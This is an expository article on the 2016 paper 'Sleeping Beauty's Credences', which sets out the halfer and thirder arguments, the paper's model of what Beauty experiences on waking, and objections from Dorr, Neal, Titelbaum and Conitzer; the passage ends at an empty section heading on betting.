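# "Sleeping Beauty's Credences": The 2016 Probability Model of the Halfer and Thirder Answers

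## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the arguments for one half and one third

Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Rafael Stern published "Sleeping Beauty's Credences" in *Philosophy of Science* in 2016. The paper is about the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how confident a person should be that a coin landed heads when she wakes from a drugged sleep and can't tell whether she has already woken once. Most people who write about the puzzle answer either 1/2 or 1/3. The five authors endorse neither answer. They proved that each follows only under a different strong assumption about what she can experience.

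### The experiment and its origins

On Sunday, researchers explain the whole plan to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. On Monday they wake her, however the coin landed, and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. While she is awake, the researchers ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

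The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) gave the first formal analysis of the puzzle in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. Their version has no sleeper and uses a decision tree in which chance goes left or right with equal probability. The decision maker reaches one decision point after left and two in a row after right, and can't tell any of the three points apart. The problem is to determine what someone at one of these points should believe about where they are.

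Piccione and Rubinstein gave two rules for assigning probabilities to the three points. The first uses long-run frequency. If the game is repeated many times, each point accounts for a third of all visits, so each gets probability 1/3. The second divides each path's probability of 1/2 equally among the points on that path, which gives 1/2 to the single point on the left and 1/4 to each of the two on the right. They used the frequency rule in the rest of the paper, but called the other one reasonable as well and said they had no firm view about which was right.

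Three years later, Elga (2000) gave the puzzle its standard form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* and argued for 1/3. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In Elga's version, the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she fell asleep. The drug doesn't have to be real, since Beauty only has to believe that the setup is as described.

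The argument has continued ever since. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) lists 1/2 and 1/3 as the two most common answers and notes that some people think the question has no determinate answer. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) describes both answers as heavily debated.

### Credence, conditioning and centered propositions

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Halfers say that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and thirders say it should be 1/3.

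Conditioning is the standard rule for changing credences. If B is everything you have newly learned, your new credence in A is your old probability of A given B, which is P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose someone rolls a die where you can't see it. Your credence in a six is 1/6. You then hear that the number is even, which had probability 1/2, so your credence in a six becomes (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. If you instead hear that the number is below seven, you divide by 1 and your credence stays at 1/6. Conditioning on something you were already certain of never changes your credences, and the usual case for 1/2 depends on this.

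A centered proposition is a claim whose truth depends on who one is or what time it is, such as "it is now Monday". Philosophers call belief in such claims self-locating. John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, shows why they treat it separately from other belief. Lingens is an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and he can believe every word of both without knowing that he is Lingens or where he is. To represent the knowledge he lacks, the philosopher David Lewis proposed centered worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it.

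Conditioning works badly for such claims. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, gives the example of a person watching an accurate clock. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00. Conditioning can never remove a certainty, so under this rule she would still be certain that it is 9:00 a minute later, when the clock reads 9:01. Anyone who wants to model beliefs about the time has to amend the rule, and much of the disagreement about Beauty is about how to amend it.

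### The case for 1/2

Cisewski and colleagues set out and examine the halfers' argument but do not adopt it. On Sunday, P(heads) = 1/2. Let E be the event that Beauty is awake during the experiment. She wakes at least once however the coin lands, so P(E) = 1. When she wakes she learns E, and P(heads given E) = (1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, traces the argument to a general principle called "inertia". If you rightly believe on Monday that a suspect is guilty, and by Tuesday you have neither gained nor lost relevant evidence and your mind is working properly, you should be just as confident on Tuesday. The principle seems to apply to Beauty. She knew all along that she would find herself awake at some unknown time, and by Monday morning she has forgotten nothing, because she is given the drug later. Hawley reports that few thirders reject inertia. Many say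 that Beauty does gain relevant evidence on waking, but Hawley found no widely accepted explanation of how that evidence is relevant.

The best-known defense of 1/2 is Lewis's 2001 reply to Elga, in which Lewis concedes more to the thirder than the argument from E does. He accepts that Beauty learns something centered when she wakes, that she is now in one of the experiment's wakings. But he denies that this is evidence for heads or for tails, and holds that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. So Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2, and her credence in tails, also 1/2, is split evenly between the two days.

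The physicist Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, restated the argument in March 2026 using Bayes' theorem, as part of a defense of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Zhang does not cite the 2016 paper, but the method is the same as in the argument from E. Beauty is sure to wake if the coin lands heads, so P(wake given heads) = 1, and she is sure to wake in any case, so P(wake) = 1. Hence

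P(heads given wake) = P(wake given heads) × P(heads) / P(wake) = 1 × (1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

Zhang then applies the formula to the thirder answer. For the probability of heads to fall from 1/2 to 1/3, the ratio P(wake given heads) / P(wake) would have to be 2/3, which would mean that Beauty might sleep through the whole experiment if the coin landed heads. Zhang calls this a very strange result.

The thirder's answer is less strange if "wake" means "awake now". Piccione and Rubinstein's second motivation for their frequency rule uses this reading. Translated to Beauty's case, it starts with four equally likely slots: heads and Monday, heads and Tuesday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday. She is awake in three of them. The probability that she is awake now is 1/2 given heads and 3/4 overall. The ratio is 2/3, and multiplying it by the prior probability of heads, 1/2, gives 1/3. The thirder doesn't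 have to say that Beauty might not wake at all if the coin lands heads. A halfer can still fairly object that nothing places Beauty at random in one of the four slots. But Zhang's formula can't settle the matter by itself, because it assumes that she learns only that she wakes at some point.

### The case for 1/3

The quick argument for 1/3 is based on counting wakings. If the experiment is run 1,000 times, the coin will land heads about 500 times, with one waking each, and tails about 500 times, with two each. About 500 of the 1,500 wakings, or one third, therefore follow heads. Zhang objects that this confuses the weight of an event with its probability. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings will come from heads in the long run, but that doesn't make the probability of heads 1/3. Both sides accept the frequencies but disagree over whether Beauty should count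 wakings or experiments, so neither the count nor Zhang's analogy will persuade someone who has already chosen which to count.

Elga mentions the count but relies on a different argument. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: it is Monday and the coin landed heads, it is Monday and the coin landed tails, or it is Tuesday and the coin landed tails.

1. Suppose Beauty were to learn that the coin landed tails. She would then be in one of the two tails wakings. They feel the same from the inside, and every uncentered claim has the same truth value in both, so she should find them equally likely. If she updates by conditioning, they must have been equally likely before she learned about the coin too. So P(Monday and tails) = P(Tuesday and tails).
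2. Suppose instead that she were to learn that it is Monday. The researchers need the coin only to decide about Tuesday, so they could just as well toss it after the Monday waking, and Elga argues that this shouldn't affect her credence. In that version she would be judging a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. By the same reasoning about conditioning, P(Monday and heads) = P(Monday and tails).
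3. All three are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3. Heads is true in only one of them, so P(heads) = 1/3.

Elga does not claim that Beauty has received new information, at least not information that rules out a possible world. He allows that she might have known on Sunday exactly what sensations she would have on Monday. But her position in time is now relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Since her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, her overall credence in heads is (2/3) × (1/2) + (1/3) × 0 = 1/3.

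Critics have challenged both equalities. Zhang says nobody disputes the one between the two tails days, but Hawley rejects it. Hawley thinks Beauty should be certain that it is Monday whenever she wakes. She would then be wrong only on a Tuesday after tails. Most readers will find this hard to accept, and Hawley concedes that the opposite seems intuitively obvious, but it does block the first step of Elga's argument.

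The equality between heads and tails on Monday gets more criticism. Zhang takes up Marc Burock's objection that when the toss comes after the Monday waking, Beauty also learns from hearing "it is Monday" that nobody has tossed the coin yet, which she can't learn if the researchers tossed it on Sunday. Zhang then has the researchers toss on Sunday, where the coin determines only whether Beauty is woken on Tuesday, and calculates that learning it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to 2/3. But that calculation starts by assigning 1/2 to "Monday and heads", which Elga denies. It therefore shows what a halfer who conditions has to say about Monday, but doesn't show that Elga's step is wrong.

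### Lewisian halfers and double halfers

Halfers also disagree about what Beauty should think once she learns that it is Monday. Lewisian halfers say her credence in heads rises to 2/3, because conditioning Lewis's numbers on Monday gives (1/2) / (3/4). Double halfers say it stays at 1/2, a view Meacham defends.

| Position | Monday and heads | Monday and tails | Tuesday and tails | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
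|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer (Meacham) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The credence of 2/3 in heads is awkward if the researchers wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. Beauty then knows that the coin is fair and has not been tossed, yet she thinks it twice as likely to land heads as tails. Lewis accepted this, arguing that learning it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future, namely that she is not in it yet, and that such evidence can properly move her credence away from the known chance.

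Meacham avoids the 2/3 by changing how Beauty updates. Beauty first divides her credence among possible worlds, then divides each world's share among the times in it that she might be at. Learning that it is Monday rules out Tuesday in the tails world, but the tails world remains possible, so it keeps its full 1/2. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, notes that halfers disagree about how to extend their position to other cases and often don't give a full generalization. The Halfer Rule, which Conitzer argues against, does give one, and it also renormalizes over worlds before dividing credence among the times within them.

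Zhang, who sides with Lewis, doubts that any such departure from conditioning is justified here. Mikaël Cozic reaches the double-halfer answer by "imaging", a rule that moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the remaining one most like it. Zhang objects that imaging suits cases where something in the world changes, such as the time on a clock, whereas the coin landed on Sunday and its result does not change.

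These positions all respond to the same conflict. Beauty wakes on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails. So if her credence in heads is 1/2 on waking, and would still be 1/2 after ordinary conditioning on "it is Monday", she must already be certain that it is Monday. Elga rejects the credence of 1/2 on waking, Lewis rejects the credence of 1/2 after she learns it is Monday, and Meacham rejects ordinary conditioning. Hawley keeps all three and accepts that Beauty is certain on waking that it is Monday.

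### What Beauty knows when she wakes

In these arguments, halfers and thirders describe Beauty's evidence only as the fact that she is awake, or that she is awake now. Cisewski and colleagues asked both sides to specify exactly what she knows when she wakes. A real person notices many things on waking, perhaps including a stiff neck or indigestion.

Some writers stipulate that the two days feel exactly alike, so that if Beauty sees a triangular shadow on the wall on Monday, she also sees one on Tuesday. Hawley reports that others, including Stalnaker and Michael Titelbaum, have pointed out that the puzzle remains even if the days feel different, as long as the differences are not evidence about the coin or the day.

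That proviso is harder to meet than it looks. On Sunday, Beauty was certain that she would be awake at some point in the experiment, but not that she would ever be awake with a stiff neck. If the coin lands tails, there are two mornings on which she might wake with one.

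## What Beauty must expect to experience for each answer to hold

Suppose Beauty thinks that each time she wakes, she has a 1 in 10 chance of a stiff neck, independent of any other awakening. The probability that she wakes with a stiff neck at least once during the experiment is then 1/10 if the coin lands heads and 19/100 if it lands tails. So when she wakes with a stiff neck, she learns something that is almost twice as likely after tails as after heads. Cisewski and colleagues built a model to calculate how what she learns from any such experience should affect her credence in heads.

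### The model

The model starts with a countable set of possible experiences, meaning a set whose members one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each experience x is a complete one and includes everything Beauty notices when she wakes. Four probabilities describe what she expects on Sunday:

- f_M(x|H) is the probability that she has experience x on Monday if the coin lands heads.
- f_M(x|T) is the probability that she has x on Monday if it lands tails.
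- f_U(x|T) is the probability that she has x on Tuesday if it lands tails. (The U stands for Tuesday, since T is already in use for tails.)
- g(x,x|T) is the probability that she has x on both days if it lands tails.

There is no Tuesday term for heads because she sleeps through that day.

When Beauty wakes with experience x, she can be sure that x occurs on Monday or Tuesday, and she conditions on this. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, a defense of 1/3 that cites the 2016 paper, points out that this evidence is not self-locating. The evidence is that x occurs on Monday or x occurs on Tuesday, and neither claim depends on what day it is now. Conditioning on evidence of this kind is called uncentered conditioning.

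After heads, the probability that x occurs on Monday or Tuesday is f_M(x|H). After tails, it is f_M(x|T) + f_U(x|T) − g(x,x|T). The last term is subtracted because adding the two days' probabilities counts twice the cases where x occurs on both days. For the stiff neck, 1/10 + 1/10 = 2/10 is too high, and subtracting the 1/100 chance of two stiff necks gives the correct 19/100. If Beauty were certain to have a stiff neck every morning, the uncorrected sum would be 2, but a probability can't exceed 1.

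The coin is fair, so the prior probabilities of 1/2 cancel in Bayes' theorem, which leaves

P(H|x) = f_M(x|H) / [f_M(x|H) + f_M(x|T) + f_U(x|T) − g(x,x|T)].

If the only thing that varies between mornings is whether Beauty's neck is stiff, her credence in heads when she wakes with a stiff neck is (1/10) / (1/10 + 19/100) = 10/29, or about 0.345. When her neck feels fine, it is (9/10) / (9/10 + 99/100) = 10/21, or about 0.476.

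### The exact conditions for 1/2 and 1/3

The formula gives 1/2 when the heads term equals everything else in the denominator. Theorem 1 turns this into an exact condition. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 for every x she might experience if and only if, for every x,

f_M(x|H) = f_M(x|T) + f_U(x|T) − g(x,x|T).

Halfers assume that every experience is exactly as likely to occur at some point in the experiment after heads as after tails. Since Beauty has two chances at each experience after tails, this requires that the second chance add nothing to the probability that the experience occurs.

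The equation implies that, after tails, Tuesday's experience is certain to repeat Monday's (Corollary 1). When both sides are summed over all x, the left side equals 1 because Beauty is sure to have some experience on Monday. On the right, the two f terms each sum to 1 for the same reason, so the values of g(x,x|T) must also sum to 1. Their sum is the probability that the two days match. Monday's experience must also have the same distribution after heads as after tails, because if the days always match, "x on Monday or Tuesday" is the same event as "x on Monday".

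Theorem 2 is the counterpart for 1/3. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3 for every x if and only if two things hold for every x:

g(x,x|T) = 0, and f_M(x|H) = [f_M(x|T) + f_U(x|T)] / 2.

Thirders assume that after tails, the two days' experiences are certain to differ, and that the probability of each experience after heads is the average of its probabilities on the two days after tails. The proof uses the same method. For the formula to give 1/3, the tails terms must add up to twice the heads term. Summed over all x, that means 2 = 2 minus the total of the g values. The g values can't be negative, so they must all be 0, which is the first condition, and the equation then reduces to the second.

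A case from Meacham meets both conditions. After tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday. After heads, a second coin decides the color of her Monday room. When she sees a black room, the formula gives (1/2) / (1/2 + 1 + 0 − 0) = 1/3, and it gives the same for a white room. The second coin is essential because if the Monday room were always black, the two days after tails would still be sure to differ, but her credence would stay at 1/2 in a black room and fall to 0 in a white one. This variant also shows why both theorems have to cover every x, since her credence can be 1/2 after one particular experience even when the days don't match.

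Meacham's updating rule gives 1/3 in the case with the second coin, because it treats Beauty's credence in possible worlds in the same uncentered way. He is therefore a halfer only about the version in which the two wakings feel identical.

Cisewski and colleagues describe the halfers' premise as "rather strong and possibly implausible", but the thirders' assumption is demanding too. If Beauty's mornings vary by chance, the two days after tails will usually differ, but they could match. The five authors find it hard to say which assumption, if either, fits the problem as its inventors intended it. In the original story, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, but that doesn't settle how likely the two days are to match.

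### Between the two answers, and outside them

Most realistic expectations satisfy neither assumption. Suppose that experiences have the same distribution f(x) on every waking, and that after tails Tuesday repeats Monday with the same probability r whatever Monday was like. Then g(x,x|T) = r × f(x), and the formula becomes

P(H|x) = f(x) / [3f(x) − r × f(x)] = 1 / (3 − r).

Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when r = 1 and 1/3 when r = 0. Every value in between corresponds to some r, so researchers could design an experiment to produce any of them. They could put a randomly chosen black or white marble by her bed on Monday, then on Tuesday keep the color the same with probability r and switch it otherwise. If nothing else varies, r = 1/2 gives a credence of 2/5. In Appendix C of their paper, Cisewski and colleagues likewise show that every value from 1/3 to 1/2 is attainable. Ackermans lists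 the paper among those holding that Beauty's credence should lie between the two usual answers, but the result shows only that such credences are possible.

Van Horn's blog post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* (2018) does not cite the 2016 paper but reaches the same range by the same method. In one of its examples, Beauty is a computer program whose only experience is a string of random zeros and ones. Before the first digit arrives, her wakings are identical and her credence in heads is 1/2. Two independent strings of k digits match with probability 1/2^k, so her credence falls to 2/5 after one digit, 4/11 after two and about 0.3334 after ten. A person takes in far more than ten binary digits on opening her eyes, and Van Horn concludes that under reasonable assumptions the answer is slightly more than 1/3.

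The formula can also give values outside this range. Suppose Beauty's memory drug often causes a stiff neck. The chance of one is 1/10 on Monday, however the coin lands, and 1/2 on Tuesday, independently of Monday. If she wakes with a stiff neck, the probability of her evidence is 1/10 after heads and 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/20 = 11/20 after tails, so her credence in heads is 2/13, or about 0.15. If her neck is fine, it is 18/37, or about 0.49. A stiff neck is evidence that it is Tuesday, and she wakes on Tuesday only after tails. Her credence in heads can't rise above 1/2 as long as Monday's experiences are equally likely after heads and after tails, because any experience x is then at least as likely to occur at some point in the experiment after tails as after heads.

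### Dorr's weather

Dorr used the same calculation as an objection in *A challenge for halfers*, some years before the 2016 paper. Roger White had considered a version of the puzzle in which each planned waking succeeds only with probability c, and reasoned that the lower c is, the more strongly Beauty's waking at least once supports tails. Dorr replied that anyone who reasons this way must also treat the weather as relevant.

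In Dorr's version, Beauty's room has a skylight. The weather is in one of n equally likely states each day, with no connection between the two days or between either day and the coin. Nothing else about her wakings varies. When she wakes and sees weather m, she learns that she wakes at least once in the experiment while the weather is in state m. After heads the probability of this is 1/n. After tails it is 1 minus the probability that both days have some other weather, so 1 − ((n − 1)/n)², which equals (2n − 1)/n². Her credence in heads becomes

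(1/n) / [1/n + (2n − 1)/n²] = n / (3n − 1).

Two independent days have the same weather with probability 1/n, so this is the earlier formula, 1/(3 − r), with r = 1/n.

| Possible states of the weather | Chance of seeing this weather at some point, after heads | Chance after tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 19/100 | 10/29 |

Dorr finds it obviously wrong that an extraneous factor like the weather should make this difference, since it has nothing to do with the coin or the schedule of wakings. Dorr adds that halfers who accept the calculation must put Beauty's credence below 1/2 unless she is certain that the shadows, the traffic noise and her own hunger will be exactly alike on both days. On their view, her credence should be very near 1/3 in any realistic version of the experiment, and 1/2 only in a far-fetched one. Dorr's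 own solution is that evidence is partly self-locating, so a list of uncentered facts leaves some of it out.

Someone who accepts the model can answer that the weather matters only through the chance that both days have the same sky. With one possible sky, Beauty was certain to make her observation, so it supports neither heads nor tails. With two, the observation is one and a half times as likely after tails as after heads, and with ten it is 1.9 times as likely. These are different pieces of evidence, so they can be expected to have different effects.

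The weather also affects Beauty's credence less as her experience gets richer. Suppose everything apart from the weather has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating exactly. Her credence is then 0.33344 without a skylight, and a skylight with ten possible skies lowers it only to 0.33334. The large jumps in the table occur only if Beauty perceives almost nothing besides the weather.

This seems a good reply, at least for real people, to the charge that the model makes Beauty's credence depend on trivia. It doesn't fully meet Dorr's objection, because in the bare case one extra possible sky still moves her credence from 1/2 to 2/5, and anyone who finds that absurd will still find it absurd even if such cases are rare. The reply also does little to help a halfer, because it relies on Beauty's credence being close to 1/3 at every ordinary waking.

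### Neal's rule and the very large universe

The statistician Neal (2006) had already proposed a general rule of this kind in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Under the rule, you condition on everything you know, including all your memories, but you state that evidence without the word "I", so you learn only that someone with exactly these memories exists.

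Neal illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. You are one of an unknown number of subjects, with every number from 1 to 20 equally likely beforehand. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got that sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 0.069. If you condition on the fact that you yourself were recruited and got it, the probability is 0.095, which Neal thinks is right. You can also get 0.095 without mentioning yourself, by conditioning on the existence of a subject who got that sequence and who also has your hair color, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. This combination is so rare that a group of 20 subjects is almost exactly 20 times as likely to include someone who has it as a single subject is to have it.

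For Beauty, the detail might be a fly that crawls up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, or a slightly different heart rate. Any exact combination of details is extremely improbable on a given day, so it is almost exactly twice as likely to occur in two wakings as in one, and her credence in heads is almost exactly 1/3. In the 2016 model, this means r is close to 0. Neal's calculation is the same, but he argues that 1/3 is correct and that the halfer's case of two identical wakings is "arguably impossible in principle". Cisewski and colleagues, by contrast, treat identical wakings as one possible assumption.

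Neal supports 1/3 with a story that involves no memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. After tails, he has a child with each of two women in different ports. After heads, he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are his child and know all this, but you have not seen the guidebook. The probability that you are an only child is 1/3, because your mother was certain to have a child after tails and had only an even chance after heads. The calculation is the same as for Meacham's black and white rooms. Two children with different mothers are sure to have different lives, so the thirders' assumption is built into the story. A halfer who has identical wakings in mind can accept Neal's answer about the child and still answer 1/2 for Beauty.

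The best-known problem for Neal's rule comes from cosmology, and both Neal and Dorr take it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the universe is large enough, every possible state of mind occurs somewhere in it, including those of people whose instruments have misled them. It is then certain under every theory of such a universe that someone has exactly this evidence, so no observation could favor one theory over another. In Beauty's case, someone would be certain to have her present experience whether the coin landed heads or tails, and Neal's rule would return her credence in heads to 1/2.

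Meacham raises a similar worry about his own rule. Suppose you divide your credence equally between normal worlds and strange ones. In the strange worlds, scientists are about to create a brain in a vat for each of the n experiences you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience rules out most of the normal worlds but none of the strange ones. If the n experiences are equally likely, your credence in the strange worlds rises from 1/2 to n/(n + 1). Meacham replies that this happens only if you start with an artificial selection of possible worlds, in which every strange world is sure to match whatever you experience next. He is less troubled by a bad result for people in outlandish situations than by one for people like us.

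Neal sets such universes aside, which he calls an interim solution. He estimates how large a universe would have to be to contain a second person with your memories. If each of the roughly 10^11 neurons in a brain stores a single bit, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. The observable universe, even with life around every star, would hold only about 10^42 observers over its whole history. A universe with a duplicate would therefore have to be roughly 10 to the power of 30 billion times larger than the part we can see. Neal doubts that the difference between an unimaginably large universe and an infinite one can matter to local questions such as Beauty's.

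That is plausible, but it is more a hope about some future rule than a defense of this one. Neal himself concedes that the rule no longer explains how observations can support theories under inflationary cosmology, which favors an infinite universe. Cosmology has not removed the problem since then. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo write in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) that the currently favored theories still allow the observable universe to be a small part of a much larger one.

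Duplicates of Beauty are less of a problem for the 2016 model because she conditions on what happens to her on two particular days. A duplicate in a distant galaxy doesn't make it true that Beauty woke with a stiff neck on Monday or Tuesday. But Beauty must know that she is the woman in the experiment and not the duplicate, which is a centered proposition in a universe that contains both.

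## Whether a credence that is sure to fall is coherent, and what Beauty should bet

In some of the cases above, Beauty can tell in advance what credence uncentered conditioning will give her. If Dorr's skylight can show only sun or rain, her credence in heads will be 2/5 whichever she sees, so she knows on Sunday that it will drop from 1/2. Thirders have used cases like this to argue that she should give up 1/2 before she looks at anything.

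### Colored paper and a hidden dime

Titelbaum (2008) described one such case, Technicolor Beauty, in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*. On Sunday night a friend of Beauty's on the research team rolls a fair die. If the roll is odd, he puts red paper where she will see it on Monday and replaces it with blue on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the order. Beauty knows the plan, and the die roll is independent of the coin flip.

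If Beauty wakes and sees red paper, her credence in heads becomes 1/3, by the same calculation as for Meacham's black and white rooms. It would also become 1/3 if she saw blue. Many halfers can accept this, since the case meets the thirders' assumption. Titelbaum added the paper to give Beauty a description that picks out today. She can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday, but she knows it is the red-paper day, and on Sunday she already had a credence that she would wake on that day.

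A halfer can object that the colored paper turns the puzzle into a different one. Titelbaum answers by considering Beauty after she wakes but before she looks at the paper. Her friend's promise gives her no information about the coin, so her credence in heads should then be the same as in the original puzzle. She is certain that she is about to see red or blue, but not both, and that her credence in heads will be 1/3 either way. Titelbaum concludes that it must already be 1/3.

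Rosenthal (2008), in *A mathematical analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem*, uses a dime in place of the paper. If the first coin lands tails, the researchers set the dime to show heads on Monday and tails on Tuesday. If it lands heads, they flip the dime. Beauty never sees the dime and may not know that it exists. If someone told her which side was up, her credence that the first coin landed heads would be 1/3 whichever side it was. Rosenthal then applies the Law of Total Probability, by which her credence in heads is the weighted average of her credences given each side of the dime. Since both are 1/3, her credence should be 1/3 even if nobody tells her about the dime.

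### Why the two colors don't average out

Cisewski and colleagues reply that the law does not apply, because "Beauty sees red" and "Beauty sees blue" both happen after tails and so don't exclude each other. Their Theorem 4 deals with such overlapping events.

On Sunday, the probability that Beauty will see red at some point is 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so it is 3/4 overall. For blue it is also 3/4. The two add up to 3/2, which means that they can't be the weights in an average. The excess of 1/2 is the probability of tails, which the sum counts twice. The correct calculation adds the contributions of the two colors and subtracts that of the overlap:

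P(heads) = 1/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 3/4 − 0 · 1/2 = 1/2.

The 0 is the probability of heads given that Beauty sees both colors. The corresponding sum for tails is 2/3 · 3/4 + 2/3 · 3/4 − 1 · 1/2, which is also 1/2. So it is consistent to give heads a probability of 1/2 overall, 1/3 given that she sees red at some point, and 1/3 given that she sees blue at some point.

But Titelbaum said "not both", which is true for a single waking, because "I am about to see red" and "I am about to see blue" exclude each other. They are also centered propositions, which the 2016 model leaves out. The reply therefore shows that someone who has already decided to ignore such propositions does not contradict herself, but not that Titelbaum was wrong to use them. *Titelbaum’s Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* (2015) makes the different criticism that Titelbaum's general theory gives the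 halfer answer once the puzzle is changed very slightly.

### Dorr's closed eyes

A predictable fall in credence seems wrong even when the arithmetic is consistent. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, if you are certain you will have a credence of 1/3 in something tomorrow, you should have that credence today. Someone who plans to condition on ordinary evidence can't violate this principle. The things she might learn exclude one another, so her present credence is the weighted average of the credences they would lead to, and an average can't be higher than every value in it. Beauty's credence can be sure to fall only because the things she might learn overlap.

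Halfers have used the principle against thirders, who give heads a credence of 1/2 on Sunday while knowing that they will give it 1/3 on Monday. Elga noted the conflict and took Beauty's case to be a counterexample to the principle. Conitzer thinks it is debatable whether thirders violate any version of the principle worth keeping. The objection depends on treating Monday separately from Tuesday, but Beauty can't tell the two days apart, and she may not wake on Tuesday at all.

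Dorr found a case in which the fall comes while Beauty is awake. She first wakes in sensory deprivation, which is exactly the same on both days if there are two. A little later she may open her eyes and see the weather. While her eyes are closed, uncentered conditioning puts her credence in heads at 1/2. But she knows that if there are many possible kinds of weather, her credence will be close to 1/3 once she looks, and that the evidence will justify the change. Dorr calls it "absurdly irrational" to stay at 1/2 before she looks. If everything she might see would justify the same lower credence, she can adopt it without looking.

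The forum post *Anthropics* makes the same objection to Neal's rule of conditioning on all one's evidence, but without using the word "I". Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or 100, with equal probability, and each copy is about to see its own long random string of zeros and ones. Before the first digit, all the copies have the same evidence, so the probability of the small universe is 1/2 under Neal's rule. Once you have seen your string, that probability drops to about 1/101, whatever the string is, because a universe with 100 copies is about 100 times as likely to contain someone who saw it. If the copies later forget long stretches of their strings, the probability moves back toward 1/2.

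One commenter answered that this is just the Sleeping Beauty problem again, and that the two probabilities are answers to slightly different questions. Another replied that no amnesia or duplication happens between the two. The same is true of Dorr's case, where Beauty takes no drug between closing her eyes and opening them. A defender of uncentered conditioning therefore can't attribute the fall in credence to memory loss.

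The overlap explains how the fall is possible, but not why Beauty should lower her credence. A visitor who asks on Wednesday whether Beauty ever saw red paper hears "yes" with probability 3/4 and then assigns heads a credence of 1/3. With probability 1/4 the visitor hears "no", and heads is then certain. The average is 1/3 · 3/4 + 1 · 1/4 = 1/2, so the visitor's credence isn't sure to fall. When Beauty wakes and sees red, she adopts the credence of a visitor who has heard "yes", but she could never have been in the position of one who hears "no". If she hadn't seen red, she would have seen blue and adopted the credence of a visitor who had asked about blue and heard "yes".

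Some philosophers hold that conditioning is required only when the things one might learn exclude one another and cover all possibilities. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, rejects a general ban on conditioning in other cases. Without some restriction, though, Beauty needs another reason to condition on "red at some point", and Theorem 4 does not provide one.

### Conitzer's two coins

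In Technicolor Beauty, a thirder accepts Beauty's credence of 1/3 after she looks and objects only to her credence of 1/2 before. Conitzer devised a case in which the credence after she looks seems wrong instead. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual drug in between. On Sunday the researchers toss two fair coins. They show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart. When she sees a coin showing heads, how confident should she be that the two coins match?

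Conitzer finds it obvious that the probability that the coins match is 1/2, since the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether another matches it. The Halfer Rule gives 1/3, because it eliminates only the case where both coins landed tails, and the coins match in one of the three equally likely cases that remain.

Cisewski and colleagues do not make this claim, but their method of conditioning gives the same number. If the coins match, the probability that Beauty sees heads at some point is 1/2. If they differ, it is 1. After she sees heads, her credence that they match is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. It is also 1/3 if she sees tails, so it is sure to fall from 1/2. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she knows that the first coin landed heads, and her credence returns to 1/2. Both changes happen within minutes, without any sleep or drug in between.

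The calculation with the overlap removed works here too, with the same numbers as for the colored paper: 1/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 3/4 − 0 · 1/2 = 1/2. It is a much less convincing defense here, because the number of wakings no longer depends on what Beauty is asked about. A thirder can easily answer 1/2 in this case, since two of the four possible wakings at which Beauty sees heads occur when both coins landed heads.

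The method does better if Beauty notices other details as well. Let e be the probability that any one waking has exactly the other details she notices now, independently of the other waking and of the coins. Her credence that the coins match is then (2 − e) / (4 − e). This is 1/3 when e is 1 and her wakings differ only in the coin, but 0.4999 when e is 1 in 1,000. A real person's credence would therefore stay very close to 1/2. The bare case still counts against the method, and it seems a more serious problem than Dorr's weather, because here the right answer is clear and the method gets it wrong.

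### The fair price of a bet on heads

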